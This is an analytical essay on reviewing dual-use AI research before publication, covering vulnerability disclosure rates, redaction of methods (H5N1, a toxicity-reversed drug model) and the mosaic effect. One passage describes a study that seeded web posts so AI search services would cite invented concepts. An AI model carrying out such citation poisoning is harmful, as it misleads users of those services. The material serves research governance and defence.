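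Many defenders cannot patch flaws as fast as they are reported. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 97, or 6 per cent, according to a count relayed by Openwall (2026), which runs a security mailing list. By 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), it had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629, or 12 per cent. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, but volunteers maintain much of this software, and some asked the company to send reports more slowly. Firms that repair their own code did much better. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Who pays for the work, the fifth question, explains much of the difference. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software.

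Outsiders have doubted the results. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic withheld details and asked for trust. This complaint is hard to answer because readers cannot check flaws that are kept secret. VulnCheck, a firm that sells information about software flaws, found in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that only 217 of 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger were marked as fixed. That comparison is too harsh, because the larger number includes findings Anthropic had not yet reported to anyone, and the ledger lists fewer fixes than the company's own summary. But even a fix rate of 12 per cent is low.

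Attackers may also learn from the patch itself. Jim Reavis of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, told TechTarget in *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* that a released patch gives an attacker a complete blueprint for an attack. The open model that turned Firefox fixes into working attacks supports his claim, so keeping quiet for 45 days after a patch protects users less than it used to.

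Secrecy can also keep useful information from defenders. According to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*, Anthropic at first required its partners to keep their findings inside the programme, and lawmakers worried that this would hinder defence elsewhere. In May, according to Quartz (2026), the company began letting partners share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, provided they followed responsible-disclosure standards.

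The contrast that Shevlane and Dafoe drew in 2020 between software and AI research depended on software being easy to repair. A single flaw is still easy to fix, but AI can now find flaws faster than people can fix them. This has narrowed the gap between the two fields, mainly because software is worse off. Yet VulnCheck knew of only two attacks among the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credited to Anthropic. That could mean that holding back details worked or, as VulnCheck suspects, that attackers had little use for these flaws. Nobody appears to have counted how often publication helped or hurt in either field, so the 2020 conclusion is a reasonable starting assumption for an AI paper. Reviewers should move away from it where the answers to the five questions are good.

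### Putting a number on the benefit

Anyone who claims that a paper will help defenders should say which defenders will use it, what they will do with it and by what date. A reviewer can check a claim like "The fraud teams at these four banks will add the detector to their call checks by next March" by asking the banks, but can't check one as vague as "The security community will benefit."

The next step is to estimate how much the named defenders could save. Suppose, with invented figures, that telephone impersonation costs bank customers £20 million a year. The banks that have agreed to use the paper and its detector handle 60 per cent of the losses, and a trial suggests that they could stop a quarter of those. They would prevent £20 million × 0.6 × 0.25, or £3 million a year, the figure assumed earlier. If the banks that agreed handled only 30 per cent of the losses, the benefit would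 be £1.5 million a year. Fraudsters would still steal an additional £2.5 million a year, so over eighteen months publication would do £1.5 million of net harm, instead of the small net benefit in the original figures.

The benefit of publishing early can continue past the date when the result would have become public anyway. Suppose the banks need a year to prepare after they first hear of the result, and another group will publish the same material in eighteen months. If the paper comes out now, the extra theft runs from now until month 18. The banks are ready in month 12 instead of month 30, so they gain eighteen months of protection. A reviewer who stopped counting at month 18 would include only six of those months and underestimate the benefit. The later months are less certain, though, because fraudsters may have changed their methods by then.

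The table compares four plans on these assumptions. A minus sign means that the plan reduces harm.

| Plan | Added theft | Fraud prevented | Net added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now, and the banks never use the detector | £3.75 million | None | £3.75 million |
| Publish now | £3.75 million | £4.5 million | −£0.75 million |
| Tell the banks now, publish in a year | £1.25 million | £4.5 million | −£3.25 million |
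| Tell the banks now, do not publish | None | £4.5 million | −£4.5 million |

Telling the banks a year before publication prevents a full year of added theft, worth £2.5 million, provided they can keep the secret. Publishing after that year still costs £1.25 million more than not publishing. To justify that cost, publication has to bring benefits that a private briefing cannot, such as help for smaller banks the researchers don't know about, criticism from other researchers, or the general value of open science. The protein-design group faced the same comparison in the summer of 2024, when the companies already had their patches.

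### How authors inflate the benefit

The most common inflated claim about a paper's benefit is that it "raises awareness". Raising awareness helps when defenders don't know about a problem and can do something about it, as the DNA companies could. Banks have known about voice fraud since at least 2019, so they learn little from another demonstration. A reviewer can ask who will learn of the problem from this paper and what they will then do differently. If the only answer is that the public will be more careful, the benefit is small and the public is left to protect itself. The publicity also reaches fraudsters, so it may be an attention hazard.

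A detector that nobody will deploy is easy to mistake for a benefit because it exists and has an accuracy figure. The reviewer should ask who will run it, on which calls or documents, who will handle the false alarms, and who will keep it up to date. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the DNA companies in the Microsoft project, wanted the group to repeat its test every six months because the AI tools it had used were already two years old. A detector released with a paper and never updated may work for the first year and mislead its users afterwards. The reviewer should count a detector's benefit as zero unless a named organisation has agreed to run and maintain it.

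Authors can also count the same benefit of a defence twice. In the voice-copying estimate, the detector helps lower the added theft and prevent £3 million a year of existing fraud. Both entries can stand if they cover different thefts, but the reviewer has to subtract from the £3 million any thefts by fraudsters whom the paper enabled.

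## Separating the conceptual insight from the operational recipe

Authors who think a paper is too hazardous to publish in full usually publish the finding and withhold the steps. The AI-search study withheld its templates, and Microsoft's group withheld its redesigned protein sequences. This approach separates the conceptual insight, which is the knowledge that something is possible or why it works, from the operational recipe, which is the steps, code, data or parameters complete enough for someone else to reproduce the result. It assumes that defenders mostly need to know that a danger exists, while misusers mostly need to know how to produce it, and a reviewer has to check that assumption for each paper.

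### Going through a paper line by line

The insight and the recipe often appear in the same paragraph, so the reviewer has to assess each detail separately. For each one, the reviewer asks whether readers would still have good reason to believe the finding without it, how long the misuser in the threat model would need to replace it, and whether any defender needs it. The best candidate for removal is a detail that adds little to the evidence and would take a misuser months to replace.

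The table applies this to the voice-copying paper, assuming the paper also reports prompts that made a commercial voice service skip its consent check.

| Part | Publish | Hold back | How a misuser might replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | The general approach and why it works | The order of the training stages and the fixes for common failures | Trial and error by a programmer |
| Parameters | The ranges tried and how much they matter | The values that worked | Automated search, at the cost of computation |
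| Code | The program that scores the results | The program that trains the network | Rewriting it from the text |
| Data | The number of speakers, their languages and how they consented | The recordings | Collecting new recordings |
| Prompts | The type of request and how often it succeeded | The exact wording | Trying variations on known prompts |

Prompts need the most care because a reader can paste one in and get the result without any skill. They also go out of date quickly, since the company that runs the service can often block them. Authors can therefore use coordinated disclosure, which means reporting the prompt to the company first and publishing its wording after the fix. This does not work if a description of the method is enough for readers to write the prompt themselves.

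Authors also have to remove a detail everywhere it occurs. A setting cut from the methods section may still be in an appendix, a figure label, a code repository or an earlier version of the preprint, or the authors may have mentioned it in a talk. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the bird flu studies described next, had presented his main result at a conference in Malta before anyone proposed cutting his paper.

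### The H5N1 papers of 2011 and 2012

In 2011 Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* reporting that altered H5N1 bird flu viruses could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for human flu. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*), but it did not spread from person to person. US officials asked the NSABB, the biosecurity advisory board, what the journals should do.

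The board's first answer followed the rule. It wanted the public to know that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, because nobody had been sure of this before, but it wanted the journals to omit the details that would let someone repeat the work. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the vote in December 2011 was unanimous. The following month, NIH (2012), the US agency that had funded the research, welcomed a decision by the two groups and other flu researchers to suspend such experiments for 60 days, though the pause lasted a year.

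The advice depended on getting the missing details to people with a good reason to have them, such as those who monitor flu viruses in birds. According to The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012), experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 discussed how to do this and agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers. Nobody could quickly set up and regulate such a system under so many national and international laws, it reports. Ken Berns, a member of the board, later said in *One Study, Two Paths* that no agency had been willing to take on the job.

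The board met again on 29 and 30 March. By then the authors had revised and clarified their manuscripts, and members also heard unpublished data and a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, after further clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the reasons on both sides:

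- The majority concluded that the revised papers were "not immediately enabling", because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They thought the data could improve surveillance, and they worried that withholding them would damage international cooperation on flu.
- The minority concluded that Fouchier's paper was immediately enabling. They also doubted that surveillance systems could use the data soon, and feared that attention to laboratory mutations would distract from the ones that arise in nature.

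The majority kept a narrower version of the rule, advising that Fouchier's paper should not include additional information that would let someone build a virus with both properties. The government accepted the board's advice in April. Collins (2012) argued in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that the information had to reach those who could use it for public health. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

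Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the board had "kicked the can down the road" on the policy questions. NIH replied in a statement to CIDRAP that it had planned the meeting to give the revised papers the most rigorous scientific review possible (*NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*).

The rule was hard to apply here because defenders and attackers needed the same details. Someone monitoring for a dangerous virus wants to know which mutations make it dangerous, and so does someone trying to create one. When defenders need the recipe, publishing only the insight gives them a warning they cannot act on. A reviewer can check for this problem early by asking two or three likely defenders what they would do with the shortened version.

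The revisions suggest that a reviewer should ask for clarifications before proposing cuts. The papers the board first judged gave some readers an exaggerated idea of what the viruses could do, and cutting the methods would have made that mistake harder to notice. The votes do not prove that the first advice was wrong, since the manuscripts, the evidence and the prospects for controlled access had all changed by March. The lack of a distribution system would matter less today, at least for protein designs, because IBBIS now runs one.

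### Forty thousand molecules in under six hours

Ten years later, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses machine learning to look for new medicines, had to apply the rule to an AI system. A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical weapons had invited the company to speak at a conference about how such technology might be misused. The company's software normally penalised molecules it predicted to be toxic. For the talk, the team changed it to reward toxicity.

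The program took less than six hours on the company's own server to propose 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. These included known chemical warfare agents and many new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic than the known agents. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins described this in a short article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. They published the idea, the number of molecules, the running time and a chart of predicted toxicity, but withheld details of the approach, which the journal's reviewers could see.

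Ekins later described the editing in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the slides for a talk. The Swiss laboratory approved the article before submission, and the editor and reviewers then made cuts beyond the authors' own. Publication took five months, and the journal released the article before telling the authors. Ekins now asks whether the work should have happened at all, a question that redaction came too late to address, and recommends weighing benefits and risks before a project starts.

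The cuts probably did little to protect the computational part. The central idea fits in one sentence, and a competent programmer could work out most of the steps from it. Urbina said in an interview that someone who could code and knew some machine learning could probably build something similar in a good weekend. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of AI in drug design, attributes the hazard to how easily the team redirected the program, and notes that nobody made or tested any of the molecules.

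People can find poisonous molecules without a computer. The subtitle of von Csefalvay's *A different shade of grey* (2022) suggests this by remarking that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* quotes the security scholar Margaret Kosal, who explains that making a predicted compound and handling it safely still takes sophisticated expertise and materials, and that new compounds are even harder because nobody has studied their properties. If design was never the main obstacle, publishing an easier way to design adds little to a misuser's chance of success.

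So the article was defensible mainly because of the steps that came after the one it described. A reviewer who looked only at how much the authors had cut would have missed this. The same cuts would have given much less protection in a paper on a method of fraud, where a computer can carry out nearly every step.

### Measurements without templates

The AI-search study applied the rule to an attack that needs no laboratory. The researchers, mostly at Fudan University in China, collected 17,211 citations from ten AI search services, then published posts to see whether the services would cite them. Eight of the ten cited an invented concept within seven days. The researchers also paid a vendor $14 for 13 posts, and one service cited the vendor's material within an hour.

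The researchers told all ten services what they had found, and six replied that they would consider the findings in future improvements. The researchers withheld their other tools as well as the templates.

Their own results raise doubts about whether the templates were the right thing to hold back. In one comparison, a single article on a site that a service often cited had more effect than over 20 matched posts on sites it rarely cited. The choice of site seems to matter a great deal, and the paper names the sites used in the experiments. The templates are easier to replace, since the researchers drafted the posts with AI assistance and any misuser could do the same. In the table's terms, they withheld something like code and published an important parameter.

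Publishing the names may still have been right. Vendors already know which sites work, and anyone can see which pages an AI search service cites. Site owners who were not among the ten services also learned that they had a problem. But the paper's argument that measurements help defenders more than manipulators does not show that every measurement should be published, so a reviewer should judge the release of the names separately from the release of the percentages.

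### Recipes often fail without skill

The best argument for the rule comes from research on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. He found that none succeeded from written sources alone, and those that did succeed had been in touch with people who had already built one. If experts often fail even with a full description, an incomplete one should stop most amateurs.

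In the trial by Hong and colleagues, most novices failed at an openly published procedure, which supports this for laboratory work. On this view, a paper's hazard depends on how much of the necessary skill it can replace. A protocol that lists materials and temperatures replaces little, so reviewers should look hardest at videos of someone's hands, ready-made kits and services that do the difficult step, which replace much more.

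Some biologists and engineers have tried to make the skill unnecessary. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* quotes a description of synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms from standard parts, as a "sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". The article traces that description to the field's promoters, whose promises of simpler biology reinforced security experts' fears of misuse. Such promises are weak evidence that untrained people can do the work, so the reviewer should ask for an example of an untrained person who has done it.

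Tacit knowledge is a weaker safeguard in machine learning than in biology, because much of the judgement needed to train a network ends up in the code and settings, which anyone can copy exactly. A failed training run also wastes only some computation, while a failed experiment with a dangerous substance may injure the experimenter. AI researchers should therefore be slower than biologists to assume that readers will get stuck.

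### Knowing that it works

The argument against the rule is that the finding may be the most valuable thing in the paper. A capable group that knows a goal is reachable will keep trying after failures that would otherwise make it stop. Suppose a group can think of five equally promising approaches to a problem, believes there is an even chance that one of them works, and plans to give up after two failures. Its chance of success is 0.5 × 2/5, or 20 per cent. If a rival then announces success without disclosing its method, and the group correctly concludes that one of its five approaches must work, it will try them all, and its chance of success rises to 100 per cent.

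A conceptual insight can be dangerous even without the operational recipe, a risk Bostrom calls an idea hazard. Since an insight mainly helps capable groups, a reviewer worried about a hostile state should put little weight on the fact that a paper withholds the recipe.

OpenAI's o1 looks like a test of this argument. When OpenAI announced the model on 12 September 2024, it said it had taught o1 to reason at length before replying by using large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. It also said that results improved with more training and more time to think. It did not publish the method in usable detail, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model 69 days later. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's announcement, it released R1 with a paper and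 the weights. By DeepSeek's figures, R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a set of hard competition mathematics problems, against 79.2 for o1.

Withholding the method gave OpenAI about four months before a well-staffed rival matched it on such tests. But we can't tell from the dates whether the announcement caused R1. DeepSeek had published the learning algorithm it later used for R1 in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, and many researchers were already working on longer chains of reasoning. R1 came 130 days after the announcement, but we don't know how long DeepSeek would have taken without it. The hint would have saved 70 days if DeepSeek had otherwise needed 200, and more than two years if it had otherwise needed three.

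Other Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Moonshot AI, released reasoning models at about the same time. They may all have followed the same hint, or the whole field may already have been close to doing so. Besides reporting success, the announcement named the general method and included several examples of the model's full reasoning. OpenAI also said in January 2025 that it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek later denied doing deliberately. If OpenAI was right, part of the recipe had leaked through the product, and the case is weaker evidence about the effect of sharing ideas alone.

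A reviewer can still use the case as a rough guide to how long a withheld method stays secret once strong laboratories know that it works. A reviewer would be wrong to apply the four months to a fraudster, or to a result that no other laboratory was pursuing.

### Can AI systems fill in the missing steps?

The rule works only if the missing steps are hard to fill in, and AI systems that can write and run research code make many of them easier. Two benchmarks provide some relevant measurements.

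In April 2025 OpenAI published PaperBench, a benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from a leading conference without the original code. The papers' authors helped divide the work into 8,316 graded requirements. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged a weighted score of 21.0 per cent. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning scored 41.4 per cent after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while the best agent on those papers scored 26.6 per cent.

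CORE-Bench, by a Princeton group that includes Kapoor, tests an easier case. Agents get the code and data from 90 published papers and have to run the code and report the results. At the hardest level, the best agent in 2024 succeeded on 21 per cent of tasks. In December 2025, after correcting errors in the grading, the group reported 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and declared the benchmark solved.

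A reader with the code can therefore now get an AI system to run it almost every time, which makes published code more useful to people with little skill than it was in 2024. Agents did much worse at rebuilding a paper from its text, but the PaperBench scores are more than a year old, and newer agents probably do better. A score of 21 per cent means that the agent did about a fifth of the work, not that it had a one in five chance of finishing. A misuser might need only one part of a paper, or might take over where the agent got stuck.

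An agent that rebuilds the missing piece in one run out of five has an 89 per cent chance of producing it at least once in ten independent runs. In software, the misuser can usually tell which run worked by trying the result, but in chemistry or biology he would have to make the thing and test it, so repeated runs help him much less.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), a survey of systems that automate research, describes agents that write and run software, find errors and change their plans. It also describes laboratories in which a machine chooses and carries out the experiments, though only within a defined area. King considers people still better at physical work and the tacit side of experiments. The need for tacit knowledge should therefore protect laboratory recipes for longer than software recipes, and the reviewer should check how much of the relevant work a machine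 can already do.

A group can test its redactions by giving an agent the shortened draft, without access to the group's files, and asking it to produce the missing piece, then doing the same with the full draft. If the agent succeeds in seven runs out of ten with the shortened draft and eight with the full one, the redaction gives almost no protection. Even if all ten runs with the shortened draft fail, the true success rate could be as high as 26 per cent, and the group should repeat the test when a better model comes out.

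Such a test will usually show that some parts are much harder to replace than others. An agent can rewrite a missing training program and search for missing settings, but it can't deduce a private dataset from a description or avoid the computing cost of training a large set of weights. As AI systems improve, withholding data and weights will probably protect software papers more than withholding code. Authors who withhold only code should assume they have gained at most a short delay, and decide who will use it.

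### What redaction costs other researchers

Withholding any detail makes a result harder to check. Whittlestone and Ovadya noted that few papers include everything needed to run the work, so it is fairer to compare a paper that withholds details with an ordinary paper than with a fully open one. But a paper about a hazard needs more checking than most, because defenders may spend money and officials may write rules based on it.

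Suppose, with invented figures, that ten banks each plan to spend £100,000 on a defence against an attack described in a paper, and that there is a 20 per cent chance that the attack doesn't really work. If nobody can check, the expected waste is £200,000. If the details are available, one team can repeat the experiment first for £30,000, and the banks can keep their money if the attack fails. Assuming the check is reliable, it saves £170,000 on average after paying for the experiment. Redacting the details would lose that saving, but it is small beside the £2.5 million a year by which leaving out the weights and adding a detector could reduce theft in the case of the voice-copying paper.

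Authors can get most of the benefit of publishing the operational details by giving the full version to one independent team, which repeats the work and publishes its verdict without the details. Peer reviewers who only read the withheld material, as they did for the drug-discovery article, can spot errors in the reasoning but can't tell whether a program gives the same results when someone else runs it. The team has to be free to publish a negative verdict. Otherwise authors could use secrecy to protect a weak result, since a frightening claim that nobody can check attracts attention whether or not it is true.

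Withheld material also gets lost when staff leave and servers close. Authors who remove material from a paper should deposit the complete version with someone who will keep it, and record why they removed each part and when they will reconsider. AI agents make this more worthwhile, since they could repeat much of the computational work with little effort for any reader who has the details. King expects such systems to make science more reproducible, but they can't confirm a result if the paper leaves out the data it depends on.

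## Checking what the paper adds when combined with other results

Someone who wants to misuse a shortened paper can also read other papers. Results that are harmless on their own can become hazardous when combined, which people who manage government data call the mosaic effect.

In a well-known privacy case from the 1990s, a Massachusetts state agency gave researchers state employees' hospital records with the names removed. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, bought the public voter list for Cambridge, where the governor, William Weld, lived. Six people on it shared his date of birth, three of them were men, and only one lived in his postal district. The hospital records also gave date of birth, sex and postal district, so she could identify the governor's medical file.

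### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson showed that published research can imply a conclusion that no author has drawn. He compared two sets of medical articles by researchers who hardly cited each other. One set reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, makes platelets less likely to clump and stops small blood vessels from tightening. The other reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, in which fingers and toes lose their blood supply in the cold, tended to have thicker blood, stickier platelets and vessels that tightened too easily. Swanson suggested giving fish oil to Raynaud's patients, which no article had done. In 1989 a small controlled trial found that fish oil helped patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying cause, but not those who had it because of another disease.

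Two findings can be linked through something they share. For example, fish oil changes the blood in certain ways, and Raynaud's patients need those changes. Findings that help a misuser can be linked in the same way. One paper might show how to remove a feature from computer-generated speech, and another might show that banks' detectors rely on that feature.

A reviewer of an article on fish oil would have had no reason to think of Raynaud's syndrome. Checking every combination is also impractical, because an organisation that produces 1,000 papers a year has almost 500,000 pairs and 166 million sets of three to check. The reviewer therefore has to start from a harm and look for the results that would enable it. Swanson's conclusion was only a hypothesis until someone ran the trial, and many combinations that look dangerous would fail in practice.

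### The mosaic theory in American secrecy law

US government lawyers have argued since at least the 1970s that harmless facts can add up to a secret, and they call this the mosaic theory. *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991), by Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site, quotes two early rulings. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), about a book by a former CIA officer, the judges reasoned that a fact may look trivial to an outsider but important to someone with a broad view. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), an appeals court compared intelligence gathering to "the construction of a mosaic".

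An appeals court applied the theory in a 1982 case over a newspaper reporter's request for the US Army's ratings of the resources of all 168 of its major combat units. Under an Army regulation, the ratings of a single unit were unclassified, and the trial judge ordered the Army to release them all, noting that people could ask for them one at a time. The appeals court reversed the order. It accepted the Army's argument that the complete list would reveal more than its parts, and relied heavily on statements by generals.

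In another case, in 1978, someone requested the titles of studies written for the National Security Council. The court let the government withhold even the unclassified titles, because their sequence and dates could show foreign analysts what had worried the President and when. But it left the requester free to ask later for the unclassified titles in scrambled order. Authors can sometimes do something similar by publishing their findings without the detail that connects them to other work.

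*Executive Order 13526* (2009), President Obama's order on government secrets, lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship. That connection must meet the usual standards for secrecy and must not already be apparent from the separate items. Under those standards, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the information stays unclassified.

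Quist thought that officials should never classify a mere compilation of unclassified items. His keystone principle was that nobody may divide a secret into parts that are all unclassified. If harmless-looking items add up to a secret, an adversary can assemble them too, so someone should have classified at least one of them earlier. He made an exception for compilers who add expert judgement, for instance by choosing the reliable figures from a mass of data. By that standard, a plain list of papers on a dangerous method adds no hazard, but a survey that identifies which methods work needs its own review.

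He also argued that because an unclassified item does no damage by definition, any number of them together do none. This assumes that damages simply add, which the mosaic theory denies. His stronger, practical point is that once every piece is public, withholding the assembled version protects only against people who can't or won't assemble it. If some pieces are still unpublished, it is worth choosing one to hold back.

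### The rule for releasing government data

Officials who publish government data have routinely had to make this check. Nextgov's *Data.gov Plus Facebook Could Cause Privacy Concerns* (2011) reports that when the federal chief information officer's staff released sensitive datasets, such as those from the nuclear regulator, the National Security Council took part in the decision. *Open Data Policy* (Burwell, VanRoekel and colleagues, 2013) told agencies to consider other public data, in any medium and from any source, before releasing anything potentially sensitive.

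Young's *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025), a White House budget office memorandum, replaced that policy but kept the duty. The memorandum remains in effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *OMB Releases OPEN Government Data Act Guidance*. Before each new release, agencies must reassess the risk that someone could identify people in anonymised data, since the risk changes as other data come out. They should remove only the minimum needed to make a dataset safe, and when the balance is doubtful, "openness should prevail".

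These rules suit AI papers quite well, except that the reviewer has to work out which capability the combined results would provide. An agency worried about privacy already knows that the risk is a name being attached to a record.

### Training methods, data recipes and test results

Suppose a company has trained a model that is very good at finding software flaws and decides not to release it. Over the next year, one group publishes a way to train models on long tasks, another explains how to turn old bug reports into practice problems, and a third reports which kinds of practice improved performance most. Each paper is ordinary research with many legitimate uses. A team that read all three and started from an open model would know much of what to build and, from the third paper's results, which experiments to skip. Those results are easy to overlook because they contain no method.

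Reviewing papers one at a time fails when each helps with a different step of the same attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack needs three steps and that a misuser has an independent 20 per cent chance of completing each one. If three papers each raise the chance for a different step to 90 per cent, any one paper alone raises the chance of completing the attack from 0.8 to 3.6 per cent, but all three together raise it to about 73 per cent.

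| Papers published | Chance that the attack succeeds | Added by the latest paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | |
| One | 3.6% | 2.8 points |
| Two | 16.2% | 12.6 points |
| Three | 72.9% | 56.7 points |

Each paper multiplies the chance of success by 4.5, so they are equally important. But a reviewer who measures only what a paper adds on the day it comes out will approve the first and be alarmed by the third, which differs only in coming out last.

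Nobody appears to have documented a case in which criminals rebuilt a withheld AI capability from separately published papers. The closest case seems to be the students' replication of GPT-2, which had no harmful aim and combined OpenAI's paper with the Grover team's code. Neither publication contained the weights that OpenAI was withholding. The example is imperfect because OpenAI's own paper supplied most of the plan, but it does show that the missing piece can come from a group working on something slightly different, with no reason to think it is supplying what someone else needs.

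### What language models can piece together

The main obstacle to combining results from two literatures used to be that someone had to read both and notice the connection. Researchers have begun to test whether language models can do this.

In 2024, Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues tested whether developers can keep a model ignorant of something by removing it from the training data when hints remain scattered across other documents. They trained models further on short texts that each gave the distance between a known city and the same unnamed city. Without being shown any examples during questioning, the model could still say that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it. Models also worked out mathematical functions from scattered pairs of inputs and outputs. They did this unreliably, especially when the models were smaller or the facts were more complex.

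Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans taught GPT-4o and a smaller model pairs of invented facts in separate texts, then asked questions that required both facts. The models failed when they had to answer immediately, although they could succeed when one of the two facts was a real one they had learned in their original training. Writing out the intermediate step removed most of the difficulty. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier. Current models usually reason at length before they answer, so the difficulty with immediate answers offers little protection today.

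A misuser is more likely to give a model a search engine than to train it on documents. BrowseComp, a benchmark that OpenAI published in April 2025, has 1,266 questions whose clues are hard to trace on the web. People who tried them without AI gave up on about 71 per cent after two hours. OpenAI's research agent answered 51.5 per cent correctly, and in February 2026 Anthropic reported 84 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The questions have short answers that are already online, so the scores measure how well a model can find scattered information. They are weaker evidence of whether it can draw a new conclusion from that information.

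One case from biology comes closer to Swanson's. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London asked Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses, how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. In two days it proposed the answer the group had reached after years of work but had not yet published. Google announced the result in February 2025. Penadés later told New Scientist that the system had put together pieces that were all in print already, including in an earlier paper of his that it had been given. A single success chosen for publicity is weak evidence of how often this works, and the researchers knew which question to ask. Still, a reviewer can no longer assume that two papers are safe together because no one reads both fields.

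### Judging strands of research

Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging strands of research as well as single papers. They consider "AI" too broad a category because the balance between helping attackers and helping defenders may be quite different for knowledge of how to build a lie detector, a robotic soldier, or a program that passes for a human on a dating app. But a single paper is too narrow, since its authors may not foresee a misuse that becomes possible only after others improve the work or apply it to a new problem. For instance, research on generating images later became useful for putting celebrities' faces into pornographic videos.

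GPT-2 shows how quickly a later result can weaken a reason for thinking a model safe. Sceptics had pointed to the difficulty of steering GPT-2 as a reason not to worry. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, criticised OpenAI for delaying its release, arguing that such models were not dangerous. Later in 2019, his own team published CTRL, a model designed to make generated text easier to control. By then he accepted that these models carried dangers and argued that this was a reason for openness.

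The three-step attack shows how the estimate can change when a strand of papers is judged together. Suppose the first paper is ready, and each of the other two has an independent 50 per cent chance of appearing within two years. By then, each of the other steps will work 55 per cent of the time on average. Publishing the first paper would then raise the attack's average chance of success from 6 to 27 per cent, a gain of 21 points, whereas the paper judged alone seemed to add only 2.8. The first paper's authors are not to blame for what others publish, but they can expect it and can still choose what to release.

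A strand of research needs a boundary so that it doesn't grow to include the whole field. A reasonable test is whether the papers improve steps in the same attack, under the same threat model. By that test, papers on copying a particular person's voice well enough to deceive a bank form a strand, but papers on speech synthesis in general do not. The reviewer should also count the benefits of the whole strand, since defenders may need several of its papers before they can build a defense.

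### A check that a reviewer can carry out

The check starts from a short list of harmful capabilities that the organisation's work might contribute to. For each one, someone who knows the field lists the pieces a misuser would need and marks each as public, in progress elsewhere, held inside the organisation or missing. Suppose the paper under review is a follow-up to the voice-copying paper and makes generated speech fast enough for live conversation. The harmful capability is then speaking in someone else's voice on a phone call to commit fraud.

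| Piece | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a voice from a short clip | Public | The earlier paper and its code |
| Making the copy sound right over a telephone line | Public | Another group's data recipe |
| Generating speech without a noticeable delay | Would become public | The paper under review |
| Knowing which settings get past banks' voice checks | Held inside | A colleague's unpublished test results |

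The paper under review would leave only one piece missing, and a colleague is about to publish that piece, so the reviewer should assess the two papers together. Following Quist's principle, the organisation can hold back one piece, preferably one that outsiders would struggle to reproduce and that few defenders need published. Here that is probably the test results, which the authors can send directly to the banks.

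Asking only whether a paper supplies the last missing piece can overlook a hazard. If two pieces are missing and two groups each hold one, both can truthfully answer no and publish in the same week. A paper that supplies the second-to-last piece should therefore get the same scrutiny as one that supplies the last, if anyone is known to be working on that final piece.

The organisation also has to keep a record across its own papers, since authors in different teams may not know what the others have released. Young requires federal agencies to list all their datasets, including those they won't publish, and to add new ones within 90 days. A research group could similarly record which pieces each project supplies and when, and repeat the check whenever a listed piece becomes public. The record would show what a misuser still lacks, so only the reviewers should have access to it.

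### The objection that it can justify withholding anything

David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, made the best-known criticism of the mosaic theory in 2005. He accepted that innocuous information can become dangerous in context, but in an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts* he called the reasoning limitless, because this could be true of almost any information. The government's claim that unknown adversaries might use a fact in some unknown way is nearly impossible to rebut, so agencies are tempted to make it when their other arguments are weak.

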